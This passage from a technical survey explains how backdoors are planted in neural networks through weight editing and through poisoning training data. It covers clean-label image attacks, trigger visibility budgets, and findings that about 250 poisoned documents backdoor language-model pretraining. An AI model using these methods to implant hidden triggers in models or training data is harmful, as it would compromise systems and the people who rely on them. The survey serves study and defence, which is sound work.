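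One version of the attack is called data-free, although it uses 20,000 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as substitute data. The passages only need to provide varied contexts for the trigger word. They aren't needed to preserve performance on the main task, because the edit doesn't affect it.

To show how much this matters, Yang and colleagues also used the Wikipedia passages to retrain whole models in the manner of BadNets.

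| Task | Clean accuracy before | After retraining the whole model | After changing one embedding | Success with one embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 92.55% | 62.39% | 92.55% | 100% |
| Long film reviews | 93.58% | 50.08% | 93.57% | 98.61% |
| Product reviews | 97.03% | 89.25% | 97.00% | 99.94% |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 91.56% | 52.70% | 91.56% | 100% |
| Do these two questions mean the same? | 91.41% | 43.23% | 91.38% | 100% |

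With the same substitute data, one method lowers some models' clean accuracy to chance, while the other barely lowers it. The tiny losses in the fourth column probably come from test texts that contain the trigger word. Unlike the attacks on image models, the second method preserves clean accuracy without assuming anything about which neurons matter.

The length of the passages used to compute the trigger's embedding mattered more than their subject. When the attacker used short film reviews, the trigger worked on only 73.11% of product reviews, which are several times longer. Using 300-word Wikipedia passages raised this to 99.94%. The trigger is a single strange word that evidently has to outweigh all the others in a text, so an embedding that works in a ten-word text may fail in one of eighty words.

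The backdoor can also survive further training. Yang and colleagues altered models using film reviews, then fine-tuned them on clean reviews as a user would. The trigger still worked at least 98.33% of the time. Ordinary reviews rarely contain the trigger word, so fine-tuning probably barely changes its embedding. The attacker can still choose which class the model outputs because the user's task keeps the same classes, unlike in the transfer experiments with BadNets and the Trojaning Attack.

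*BadEdit* (2024) applies weight editing to large language models that generate text. It builds on model editing methods, which change single facts stored in a model's weights without retraining it. The attack reportedly needs about 15 samples, far fewer than the 20,000 passages above, though it still requires some data.

### What a few samples still provide

An attacker with samples can test which weights are safe to change. Hong and colleagues altered the filters of a convolutional network one at a time and found that, for about 90% of them, accuracy fell by less than 5%. This redundancy helps to explain why Cao and colleagues can randomly choose which weights to change and usually do little harm to accuracy.

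Choosing filters at random becomes riskier as networks get deeper. If 90% of the filters in every layer were safe, an attacker who picked one in each of two layers would avoid the important ones 81% of the time. With 50 layers, this would fall to about 0.5%, and the attacker would hit five important filters on average. The 90% figure comes from a much smaller network than the ImageNet models, but their greater depth may have contributed to their larger losses.

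With even 100 samples, an attacker can avoid removing the neurons that matter most. If removing a neuron spoils 5% of the model's answers, an attacker testing 100 samples would see at least one new error more than 99% of the time. If removing it spoils only 1%, the attacker would see no new errors about 37% of the time, so small losses from removing several neurons can add up unnoticed.

An attack that uses samples can do worse than one that doesn't, because the number of neurons the attacker changes also matters. Cao and colleagues compared their attack with the handcrafted one on the small MNIST network, giving the handcrafted attack 10,000 training images, far more than Hong and colleagues had needed. The handcrafted attack reduced clean accuracy by 1.20 points and reached 94.59% success, while the attack without data reduced it by 0.98 points and reached 100%. The handcrafted attack normally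 alters between 3% and 10% of the neurons in each layer, so it can do more damage. Cao and colleagues hope to find a way to pick safer neurons without data on ImageNet, where choosing them blindly does the most harm.

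## Poisoning a training set the attacker cannot see

An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's training data doesn't have to teach the model its main task, because the victim's own training does that. Suppose a freelance photographer sells 20 pictures to the photo agency, which mixes them with 5,000 others and trains its own model. It is hard for the photographer to implant a backdoor with so few of the pictures, without knowing what the others show, which network the agency will use or how long it will train.

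### How few pictures are enough

Chen and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker in 2017. Their smallest attack added five pictures to a training set of about 600,000. The five were copies of one person's photograph, each with faint random noise and labelled with another person's name. In all ten trials, the trained model gave that name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. The attack works only on pictures almost identical to that photograph, because the whole photograph is the trigger.

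A trigger that works on any face requires more pictures, and the number depends heavily on the pattern. With 57 pictures, purple sunglasses blended faintly into the faces gave a success rate above 90%, while large black-framed glasses gave 7.25%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 pictures, every pair of glasses they tried worked more than 90% of the time.

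The number of poisoned pictures an attacker needs also depends on how the victim trains the model. When Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of VGG-Face, the sunglasses needed 230 pictures to reach an attack success rate of 93.13%, but a pattern of random noise needed only 11 to reach 99.86%. An attacker who does not know the training method cannot tell how many pictures a trigger will need.

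The attacker's 57 pictures are only about 0.01% of the 600,000 in the collection, but the attacker labels them all with one person's name. The collection has about 470 pictures per person on average, so the poisoned pictures would make up about 11% of those labelled with a typical target's name. Similarly, the photographer's 20 pictures would be a small share of the agency's collection but a much larger share of one politician's pictures.

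Chen and colleagues' attacker never sees the training set, but in the experiments the attacker has face pictures from the same collection of YouTube videos. A harder test used photographs of five friends in real glasses. For each friend, the poisoned pictures included 20 photographs of the other four. With sunglasses, the success rate reached 100% for two of the friends with 40 poisoned pictures, but stayed below 100% for the other three even with 200.

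### Why correct labels make poisoning harder

These attacks mislabel pictures, which a person checking the data could notice. In clean-label poisoning, every added picture is labeled correctly. The photographer could sell only correctly named pictures of the target politician wearing the trigger glasses. The agency would have no reason to reject them, but training on them would teach the model almost nothing about the glasses.

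The slope of the loss explains why. Suppose the model gives each picture a score s for the target politician and converts it into a probability P = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If a picture is labeled with the target's name, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight linking the glasses to that name is P − 1.

| Picture labelled with the target's name | Score s | Probability P | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another politician in the glasses | −5 | 0.007 | −0.993 |
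| The target in the glasses | 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 |
| The target in the glasses, with the face obscured | 0.5 | 0.622 | −0.378 |

The falsely labelled picture moves the weight about 150 times as far as the correctly labelled one, because the network can already predict the name from the target's face in the correctly labelled picture.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, compared false and correct labels on CIFAR-10 by putting a BadNets-style patch on 25 of the 50,000 training images. The patch worked on 88.12% of test images from other classes when the patched training images had false labels, but on only 2.60% when the labels were correct. With correct labels, arbitrary triggers had a success rate above 90% only when about 70% of the target class's training images carried them. At that level, accuracy on clean images of that class had fallen from 94% to around 85%, which an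 owner who checked each class separately would probably notice.

Earlier clean-label attacks reduced the number of poisoned pictures needed by making the target class's natural features harder to learn, or by making the poisoned pictures resemble triggered pictures of other classes inside the network. Both approaches needed examples from the other classes. Zeng and colleagues point out that a contributor often has only their own data. A person who sends pictures of themselves to a face-recognition company may not know who else is in the collection.

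### Computing the trigger on a surrogate model

Zeng and colleagues' attacker has only examples of the target class and public pictures related to the task. The attacker first trains a surrogate model on the public pictures, then briefly fine-tunes it on the target class. To attack CIFAR-10, the researchers took the public pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, using only classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-10.

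Next, the attacker keeps the surrogate's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find a faint pattern that makes pictures of the target class look even more typical of it. The attacker adds this pattern to a few correctly labelled pictures and supplies them to the victim. Because the pattern's features already indicate the target class, the victim's model does not have to learn an arbitrary association.

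The attacker also triples the pattern's strength when using the backdoor, on the grounds that people inspect inputs to a running system less carefully than training data. A small change during training can then have a large effect in use. In the toy model, suppose the pattern adds 1 to the target's score before poisoning and 2 afterwards. At triple strength, it adds 6 after poisoning, which takes another politician from −5 to 1 and makes the target the more likely answer. Without poisoning, it would add only 3 and leave the score at −2.

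On CIFAR-10, 25 poisoned images gave the attack a 97.36% success rate. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean images was 95.20%, compared with 95.59% for a model trained without poison. On PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 public figures, three poisoned images out of 12,454 gave a 99.89% success rate. Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to faces varying less than general photographs, and partly to the larger images, which leave more room for the pattern.

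The surrogate does not have to match the victim's network closely. Across nine surrogate-victim pairings of three architectures on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate ranged from 82.05% to 100%. GoogLeNet, the most accurate of the three, was the best surrogate for every victim, which suggests that a surrogate's quality matters more than its resemblance to the victim. The attack succeeded 85.88% of the time even with a surrogate trained only on the public pictures, although the attacker still used images of the target class to compute the pattern.

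A pattern built this way is a positive trigger in Huang and colleagues' sense because it is designed to push even an unpoisoned model towards the target. The main results table lists a success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model but does not identify the trigger used. If that trigger was this pattern at triple strength, almost all of the 97.36% comes from the poisoning. Otherwise, some of that rate may come from the pattern alone.

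Keeping the labels correct also means that someone who supplies only photos of their own face can make the model mistake other people for them, but cannot make it mistake them for a colleague. An employee could use such an attack to let accomplices past a door camera.

### Obscuring the target class

*DFB* removes the need for examples from the victim's training set. The attacker knows only that one class is, say, frogs, and collects public pictures of frogs and other things. The attacker trains one network to tell frogs from everything else, then trains a second to produce faint changes that stop the first from recognising frogs. The changed pictures still look like frogs to a person, so the label "frog" remains correct.

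This corresponds to the third row of the slope table. Once the natural features are weak, they no longer explain the label, so training strengthens the link between the trigger and the target class. To test this, the researchers applied the trigger to images and measured a clean model's loss on them. The loss here is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. For CIFAR-10 frogs, the loss rose from 0.0009 to 0.844, equivalent to a drop in P from 99.9% to 43%. For Tiny-ImageNet frogs, it rose from 0.006 to 5.28, equivalent to a P of about 0.5%.

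The table compares both clean-label attacks with an ordinary patch on the same number of falsely labelled images. Shares marked "about" are based on the assumption that the target class is of average size.

| Attack | Training set | Poisoned images | Share of target class | Success | Success of falsely labelled patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 | 0.5% | 97.36% | 88.12% |
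| Zeng and colleagues | PubFig faces | 3 of 12,454 | about 2% | 99.89% | 0.00% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 50 of 100,000 | 10% | 85.81% | 0.39% |
| *DFB* | CIFAR-10 | 50 of 50,000 | 1% | 98.8% | 93.7% |
| *DFB* | Tiny-ImageNet | 25 of 100,000 | 5% | 77.8% | 1.4% |
| *DFB* | Traffic signs | 20 of 4,173 | about 28% | 73.4% | 41.3% |

On CIFAR-10, a crude patch with false labels does almost as well as the newer attacks, whose main advantage there is that they work with correct labels. On the other training sets, a computed trigger makes a much larger difference. The share of the target class that must be poisoned is a better measure of the attacker's task than the share of the whole training set. To repeat the Tiny-ImageNet result of Zeng and colleagues, an attacker would have to supply or alter one in ten pictures of the target class.

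The evidence that *DFB* works without training data is weaker than its name suggests. One of its two versions computes a separate trigger for each poisoned picture, and the published procedure takes those pictures from the victim's training set. The other version computes one fixed trigger from public pictures, which fits the stated threat model better, and the table shows its results. In practice, a contributor would put that trigger on their own frog pictures, which might differ from the victim's in style, lighting or background.

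### Five images in 50,000

Feng and colleagues report success with even fewer images. Their attacker uses a surrogate to compute a faint pattern that makes triggered images of all classes produce nearly the same internal features. They argue that these features fall in a region between the classes where few clean examples influence the model's answer. A handful of poisoned images can set the answer for the whole region. The same pattern can work for any target class, so the attacker does not need to know what the target looks like.

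At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, which is five images for CIFAR-10, their black-box attacks succeeded between 87.4% and 100% of the time across three datasets and six architectures. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues' attack succeeded only 39.1% of the time, apparently with the same five images. The success rate of their own attacks rose with more surrogate data. It was about 90% to 92% when the surrogate dataset was 5% of the size of the training set, and at least 99.5% when it was 15% to 20%.

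On Tiny-ImageNet, the poisoned ResNet-34 model was up to 7.6 points less accurate than the clean one, although 0.01% of that training set is ten images. Ten images are unlikely to do so much damage, so the two models may have differed in some other way. Feng and colleagues define the black-box setting as one where the attacker has no knowledge of the victim's data or model, but their description of the experiments mentions only a mismatch in architecture, so it is unclear how much the attacker knew.

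### What the attacker loses by not seeing the rest

Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, studied an attacker who can see the whole training set and choose which images to poison. They trained a model on a poisoned set and counted how often it learned each poisoned image and then got it wrong again. Images that the model never forgot contributed little, and removing up to 40% of the poisoned images on this basis barely lowered the success rate. They then replaced the least useful images with random new ones and repeated the process.

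The chosen images matched the success of random ones with 9% to 59% fewer images, even when the victim used a different network or different training settings. Choosing a good trigger can save more. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the purple sunglasses needed about a tenth as many pictures as the black-framed glasses.

However, the random choice in this comparison draws on the whole training set, so the poisoned images are varied. An attacker who controls only one of several data sources may have a much narrower selection. If the photographer has pictures of only one other politician, the model might learn to associate the target's name with that politician in glasses, rather than with anyone wearing the glasses.

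*Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) reports that earlier attacks became less effective when the attacker lacked access to the full training set, a setting it calls data-constrained. It proposes three techniques that recover some of the lost effectiveness using CLIP, a public model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP already recognises a wide range of visual features, so the attacker doesn't need to collect enough data to train a surrogate model first.

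### A surrogate built from partial data

*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attacks segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel of a picture. A self-driving car might use one to separate road, pavement, cars and people. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the part of the training set they will poison and on similar driving pictures from elsewhere. The surrogate helps the attacker choose the trigger's shape, size, position and strength, and find pairs of classes that the network represents similarly, such as cars and road. The attacker then adds the trigger to some pictures and changes the labels of the relevant pixels, so this is not a clean-label attack.

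With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, the attacks changed 85% to 93% of the pixels they were meant to change. The main results, 91% to 98%, match the figures for poisoning 20%. These poisoning rates are hundreds of times higher than those in the CIFAR-10 attacks, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

Many of the choices guided by the surrogate made little difference. When the attack relabelled cars as people, four trigger shapes gave success rates between 92.8% and 93.7%. When it relabelled cars as one of 11 background classes, the rate stayed between 90.6% and 94.3%, even for classes that the surrogate represented very differently from cars. The trigger's position mattered more, as a trigger at the centre of a car caused 94.3% of the car's pixels to be labelled as road, compared with 70.1% for a trigger elsewhere in the picture.

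The attack's success rate varied most with the victim's data. The attack made the model label 94.3% of car pixels as road, but only 75.0% of person pixels, 40.5% of rider pixels and 1.4% of train pixels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the last figure to the small number of trains in the training set. An attacker who sees only part of that set could misjudge how common a class is and plan an attack that is very unlikely to work.

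### A fixed number of documents for language models

Language models first learn from huge collections of text, in a stage called pretraining. Much of this text comes from public web pages, so many people can add examples even if they see only a tiny part of the rest. Earlier research on poisoning pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a certain percentage of the text. On that assumption, larger models should be harder to poison, because they learn from more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it.

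In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), giving larger models more text, as is usual in practice. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

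If each poisoned document were 1,000 tokens long, 250 of them would make up about one token in 24,000 of the smallest training set and one in a million of the largest. This drop probably matters so little because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so more clean text adds few examples that could weaken the link between the phrase and the gibberish. The rare trigger words in Yang and colleagues' attack on BERT still worked after fine-tuning on clean reviews for a similar reason.

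Souly and colleagues also varied the ratio of poisoned to clean text in smaller experiments, and placed the poisoned documents unevenly through training. They found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and it lets an attacker disrupt a model but not control what it says. The pretraining result does not show that 250 documents could make a model write insecure code on command, or that such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The largest model tested was also small by current standards. An attacker would still have to get the documents past any filters the developer uses, and would not know in advance how many would reach the training set.

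## The distortion budget: how visible a trigger may be

If someone at the photo agency looks through the training pictures, they may wonder why nine different politicians are wearing the same glasses. An attacker who expects such a check has to limit how much the trigger changes a picture. This limit is the distortion budget. In symbols,

D(x, T(x)) ≤ ε

where x is the original picture, T(x) is the picture with the trigger, D measures the difference between them, and ε is the largest difference the attacker will accept. Researchers choose both D and ε for themselves, so two triggers that their designers call imperceptible can look very different.

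### Ways to measure the change

The simplest distortion budget caps how much a trigger may change any single brightness value in an image. A 32 × 32 colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of these values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Image files normally store 256 levels of brightness, so researchers usually give the cap in steps of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. A cap of 8/255 is about 0.031.

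Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image change by 8/255, the distance is √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74. At 24/255 it is 5.22. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 gives 12.2, so a Euclidean limit means little unless the image size is also known.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, removes the dependence on size by using the average squared change (MSE). *3S-Attack* and *DSBA*, two recent backdoor papers, both use the standard formula

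PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

where MAX is the largest possible value, here 1. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher number means a smaller change. Changing every value by 8/255 gives 30.1 dB, and 24/255 gives 20.5 dB. These are the worst cases under each cap, because any value that changes by less raises the ratio.

For a patch, researchers often report only its area and transparency. Suppose a patch covers 7% of the image with a blend ratio α of 0.3 (30% opacity). If it puts white over black, each value under it changes by 0.3, so the average squared change across the image is 0.07 × 0.3² = 0.0063 and the PSNR is 22.0 dB. Faint noise that changes every value in the image by about 0.079 has the same energy.

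| Change to a 32 × 32 colour image | Largest change | Euclidean distance | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 30.1 dB |
| Every value by 24/255 | 0.094 | 5.22 | 20.5 dB |
| Patch over 7% of the image, 30% opacity | 0.300 | 4.40 | 22.0 dB |
| Noise with the same energy as the patch | 0.079 | 4.40 | 22.0 dB |

The patch looks like a faint square in one place, and the noise looks like grain over the whole picture. A cap of 24/255 on the change to any pixel value would allow the noise but not the patch, while a minimum PSNR of 22 dB would allow both.

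Structural similarity, or SSIM, tries to come closer to what people see. *3S-Attack* (2025) gives it as

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

where μ is the average brightness of each image, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ measures how far the two images vary together, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Identical images score 1. Take a region with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, and ignore the constants. Brightening every value by 0.1 gives an SSIM of 0.98. Adding random noise of ±0.1 gives 0.89, although the PSNR is 20 dB in both cases. In a smoother region, with a variance of 0.0025, the same noise gives only 0.33. This fits everyday experience, since grain is easier to see in a clear sky than in a hedge.

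Learned perceptual distance, or LPIPS, compares the features that a trained neural network computes from the two images. *DSBA* (2026) describes it as a measure of higher-level differences. Lower values mean the images are more alike, so a stealthy trigger must have a low LPIPS in addition to high SSIM and PSNR.

None of these measures can replace asking people whether they notice the trigger. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022) argue in *BppAttack* that neither SSIM nor pixel-based distances match human vision. Most of the measures also average over the whole image, so a small but obvious patch can score well.

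### How size and transparency affected the Trojaning Attack

Liu and colleagues varied the transparency of their trigger for VGG-Face. The PSNR column below gives worst-case values, calculated for a patch covering 7% of the image.

| Transparency | Blend ratio α | Lowest possible PSNR | Clean accuracy | Success on original faces | Success on outside faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 11.5 dB | 72.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
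| 30% | 0.7 | 14.6 dB | 71.7% | 86.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 17.6 dB | 72.0% | 59.2% | 98.7% |
| 70% | 0.3 | 22.0 dB | 71.8% | 36.2% | 91.0% |

Making the trigger fainter cut the attack's success rate by almost two thirds on people in the original training data, but by only 9 points on strangers. The earlier toy model of the attack may explain the difference. In that model, the full-strength trigger gave the target a logit of 23. If a trigger at 30% opacity raises the chosen neuron's activation to 30 instead of 100, the logit is only 0.2 × 30 + 3 = 9. That is still higher than a stranger's best logit of 3, but lower than the 12 that a politician in the training data gets for their own name. An attacker who tested the faint trigger only on public faces would see a 91% success rate and have little reason to make the trigger stronger.

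They also varied the trigger's size.

| Share of the image | Clean accuracy | Success on original faces | Success on outside faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 55.2% | 71.5% | 100% |
| 7% | 72.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| 10% | 78.0% | 100% | 100% |

The results for the 7% trigger match those for 0% transparency exactly, so the triggers in the size test were evidently opaque. Shrinking the trigger reduced both success and clean accuracy, whereas making it more transparent did not reduce clean accuracy. The reason for this difference is unclear, but a small trigger may excite the chosen neuron less, so that retraining has to change the weights more. Tests on outside faces again barely revealed the loss of clean accuracy. With the 4% trigger, accuracy on the original faces fell by 22.8 points, while the score for how consistently the model represents outside faces fell by only 1.5.

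The shape of the trigger mattered too. A square worked on 86.8% of original faces and a logo on 95.5%, but a watermark spread across the picture worked on only 59.1%. Liu and colleagues explain that some layers pass on only the largest activation in each region, so a thinly spread pattern is more likely to get lost.

These results are easy to misread because the paper uses "transparency" in two ways. In the transparency test, 70% is the faintest trigger. The paper's summary of all five models also gives the face trigger a transparency of 70%, yet reports 95.5% success on original faces and a clean accuracy of 75.4%. The square in the test of shapes has these same results, and so does the square at 30% transparency. The paper also gives the age model's trigger a transparency of 70% in the summary but 30% in a later section. The summary's 70% is therefore almost certainly opacity, which means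 the headline results come from a fairly solid trigger.

### What the trigger does without the backdoor

A larger budget also makes it harder to tell what the backdoor contributes. Suppose an unmodified model scores a politician's own name 4 points above the target's, and that changing any of the picture's 3,072 values shifts this lead by 0.02 times the change. If the attacker moves every value by 8/255 in whichever direction shrinks the lead, it falls by 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 = 1.9, and the model still gives the right name. At 24/255 it falls by 5.8, and the model gives the target's name without a backdoor. A random pattern that moves every value by 24/255 would typically shift the lead by only about 0.1, because most of its effects cancel out.

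A researcher can test what the trigger does without the backdoor by applying the finished trigger to the unmodified model. Choudhary and colleagues, whose attack comes with a proof that it is hard to detect, ran this test on a trigger with a distortion cap of 24/255 and averaged each result over ten runs.

| Dataset and network | Success on altered model | Success on unmodified model | Difference |
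|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 99.5% | 0.3% | 99.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 1.8% | 91.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 99.6% | 18.6% | 81.0 points |
| House numbers, small convolutional network | 75.5% | 28.6% | 46.9 points |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 0.9% | 79.5 points |
| House numbers, vision transformer | 95.5% | 0.4% | 95.1 points |
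| Traffic signs, small convolutional network | 75.0% | 11.6% | 63.4 points |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 2.8% | 58.0 points |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | 70.8% | 1.2% | 69.6 points |

In six of the nine settings, the trigger had almost no effect on the unmodified model. For the small network that reads house numbers, the trigger alone accounts for more than a third of the attack's success rate. The 18.6% average for the CIFAR-10 transformer has a standard deviation of 35.5 points, so the runs must have differed widely. A trigger that fooled the unmodified model about 90% of the time in two runs and almost never in the other eight would produce similar figures.

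Choudhary and colleagues compute their trigger to push the network's internal features in a hidden direction, not to raise the target's score, so any success on the unmodified model is a side effect. Other attackers aim for that success. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a separate trigger for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that an unmodified public model gives the chosen answers. They then poison as little as 0.16% of the training set, about two images per class, and report success rates of up to 91.3%. With so few poisoned images, it matters a great deal how often the same triggers fool a model trained on clean data.

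Liu and colleagues ran a rough version of this control when they computed a trigger for the target's output neuron and tested it without retraining the model. The trigger failed on most original faces, so even a large, solid patch does not automatically fool an unmodified model.

### Warping, rounding and a new trigger for every image

Attackers can also hide a trigger by changing the picture in ways people tend to overlook. *WaNet* (2021) slightly bends and stretches the whole image. Suppose a row of pixels crosses a sharp edge, with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Moving the row by half a pixel gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. One value has changed by 0.3, almost ten times a cap of 8/255, but a viewer could see only that the edge had moved very slightly. Flat areas don't change at all. A cap on the change to each value would therefore rule out a warp that people might accept.

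The model has to learn one particular warp, or any distorted photograph could set off the backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which applies the attack to the image-and-caption model CLIP, describes preventing this by adding random warps to some training images while keeping their correct labels. The attack succeeded between 80.07% and 98.68% of the time on the parts of eight datasets used in training, and between 44.36% and 98.44% on the unseen parts.

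*BppAttack* reduces the number of colours instead. An ordinary image has 256 levels per colour channel, and the attack normally rounds them to 32. A brightness of 200 (out of 255) becomes 197, the nearest remaining level. Rounding alone never moves a value by more than about 4, but it can produce visible bands in a smooth sky, where many neighbouring pixels jump to the same level. To avoid this, the attacker also uses dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. An area with a brightness of 200 becomes a fine mixture of about two thirds 197 and one third 206, which looks like 200 from a distance.

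With this trigger, Wang and colleagues achieved 99.91% success on CIFAR-10 and reduced clean accuracy from 94.88% to 94.54%. Warping reached 99.55% success and 94.15% clean accuracy in the same tests. Wang and colleagues' success rate fell when they kept 128 levels instead of 32, because the altered images were hard for the model to distinguish from clean ones. Both attacks assume the attacker controls the data and the training process. Wang and colleagues needed that control because such a small change was difficult to learn through ordinary training on poisoned images.

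A warp uses the same displacements in every picture, but rounding and dithering produce a different pattern of changes each time. *DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) goes further and trains a second network to compute a trigger tailored to each image that changes no value by more than 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 97.8% of the time with 250 poisoned images and always succeeded with 500. Training also rewards triggers, with a small weight, for making a clean classifier choose the target class. The main results table has no row for an unmodified model, so it does not show how much of the success comes from the trigger alone and how much from the backdoor.

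Generating a separate trigger for each image suits an attacker with plenty of data, since the network that generates the triggers has to learn from many images. An attacker can compute warping and rounding triggers without any data, but still needs a way to make the model respond to them.

### What recent papers count as invisible

The budgets in papers from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. The last column converts each cap into the lowest PSNR it allows, except where the researchers set or measured the PSNR themselves.

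| Source | Reported budget or distortion | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| *DSA* | No value changes by more than 4/255 | at least 36.1 dB |
| Lin and colleagues | Penalty for images below 30 dB | 30 dB, with tests from 26 to 34 dB |
| *Lilith* | Largest change about 27/255 on average | 24.8 dB, measured |
| Choudhary and colleagues | No value changes by more than 24/255 | at least 20.5 dB |
| *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* | Caps of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 | at least 30.1, 24.0 and 18.0 dB |
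| *IPBA* | SSIM mostly above 0.98 | – |

The loosest cap is eight times the strictest, so it allows 64 times as much energy. *Lilith* (2026) describes its triggers as visually subtle, with an LPIPS of 0.0335. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), which computes alternative triggers for existing backdoors, calls these triggers stealthy even at 32/255, where LPIPS stays below 0.29. It also describes SSIM scores above 0.49 as high, whereas most images in *IPBA* (2025), an attack on federated learning, score above 0.98.

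Lin and colleagues chose 30 dB because most earlier invisible attacks fell between 26 and 34 dB. This makes their results comparable with earlier work, but it does not show that people cannot see a change of 30 dB. Training can also produce images below this limit. An image at 28 dB adds 2 to the training loss, but a more effective trigger can offset that penalty.

Papers can rate the visibility of the same trigger differently. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports an LPIPS below 0.11 for the BadNets patch and calls that low. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) reports a high LPIPS for BadNets and calls the patch visually obvious. The patches may have differed in size or colour. A patch that covers little of the image also has little effect on a score averaged over the whole image, even though a person would see a bright square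 in the corner in either case.

### Who would notice?

*WaNet* is one of two studies that asked people to find the altered images. The researchers mixed 25 pictures of traffic signs with an altered copy of each, explained the attack to the participants and asked them which of the 50 pictures were altered. With WaNet's warping, 28% of all answers were wrong, four times the highest rate for an earlier attack. Participants took 38.6% of the warped pictures for clean ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

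Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 40 people and added their own attack.

| Trigger | Altered pictures that people judged clean | Clean pictures that people judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Faint overlay | 2.3% | 7.2% |
| Added reflection | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| Warping | 42.0% | 21.8% |
| Rounding and dithering | 50.7% | 48.1% |

The figures for warping are close to those in the original study, so the result seems reliable for this kind of image. People spotted rounding and dithering no better than chance. People who knew what to look for found the faint overlay more often than they found a patch, so a trigger can be faint and still be noticed.

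Both studies used traffic signs from the same collection, and Wang and colleagues list its images at only 32 × 32 pixels. A large photograph gives the viewer more detail to inspect. The participants were also unusually alert. An employee who is not expecting an attack might miss a warp far more often and think nothing of a sticker on a sign.

Software can detect things that people miss. An image with only 32 levels per colour channel looks normal, but a program that counts the levels would flag it at once. Wang and colleagues suggest that a check of colour depth could detect their attack. The defence in *An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TROJDEF)* (Liu, Khreishah and colleagues, 2022) tests how stable the model's answer is, regardless of how the picture looks. It adds random noise to an input many times and compares how often the two most common answers occur. If ten noisy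 copies of a triggered photograph all produce the target's name, the gap is 10 − 0 = 10. A clean photograph might produce the right name six times and another name three times, a gap of 3. An unusually large gap suggests a trigger. In nearly all the paper's experiments, the defence missed fewer than 0.5% of triggered inputs while wrongly rejecting 1% of clean ones.

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* scores how well backdoors blend into the model's internal processing and finds that less visible triggers do not tend to score higher. BadNets, for example, is easier to see than warping but blends in better. In *DSA*, Wang and colleagues likewise argue that a small change to the input does not determine whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. A tight distortion budget therefore mainly helps hide the trigger from people.

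Sometimes nobody looks at the pictures, as when an unattended door camera sends them straight to the model. How visible a trigger may be also depends on the attacker's method. Someone who poisons a training set has to get altered pictures past whoever checks the data, and later has to present the trigger to the finished system. Zeng and colleagues' attacker, who tripled the trigger's strength after training, in effect had a strict budget for the training data and a looser one for use. Someone who edits the weights of a downloaded model only has to present the trigger, so they can do without the strict budget.

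### Objects, sounds and sentences

A limit on pixel changes makes little sense for a physical trigger. The yellow note on the stop sign, the glasses and the roadside billboard are all plainly visible. Liu and colleagues list the billboard's size as not applicable and call the billboard stealthy because billboards are common. The printer, the lighting and the camera could also each alter the picture by more than 4/255, which could obscure a printed pattern that faint.

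For physical objects, the budget depends on how out of place the trigger looks. In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) introduce Odysseus, a collection of more than 3,000 clean and backdoored models. They mention hats and graffiti as triggers that seem to be a natural part of a scene. They also write that a good trigger should rarely or never occur where the model is in use, so that the attacker controls when the backdoor activates. These aims conflict because innocent people may also wear a hat ordinary enough to escape attention.

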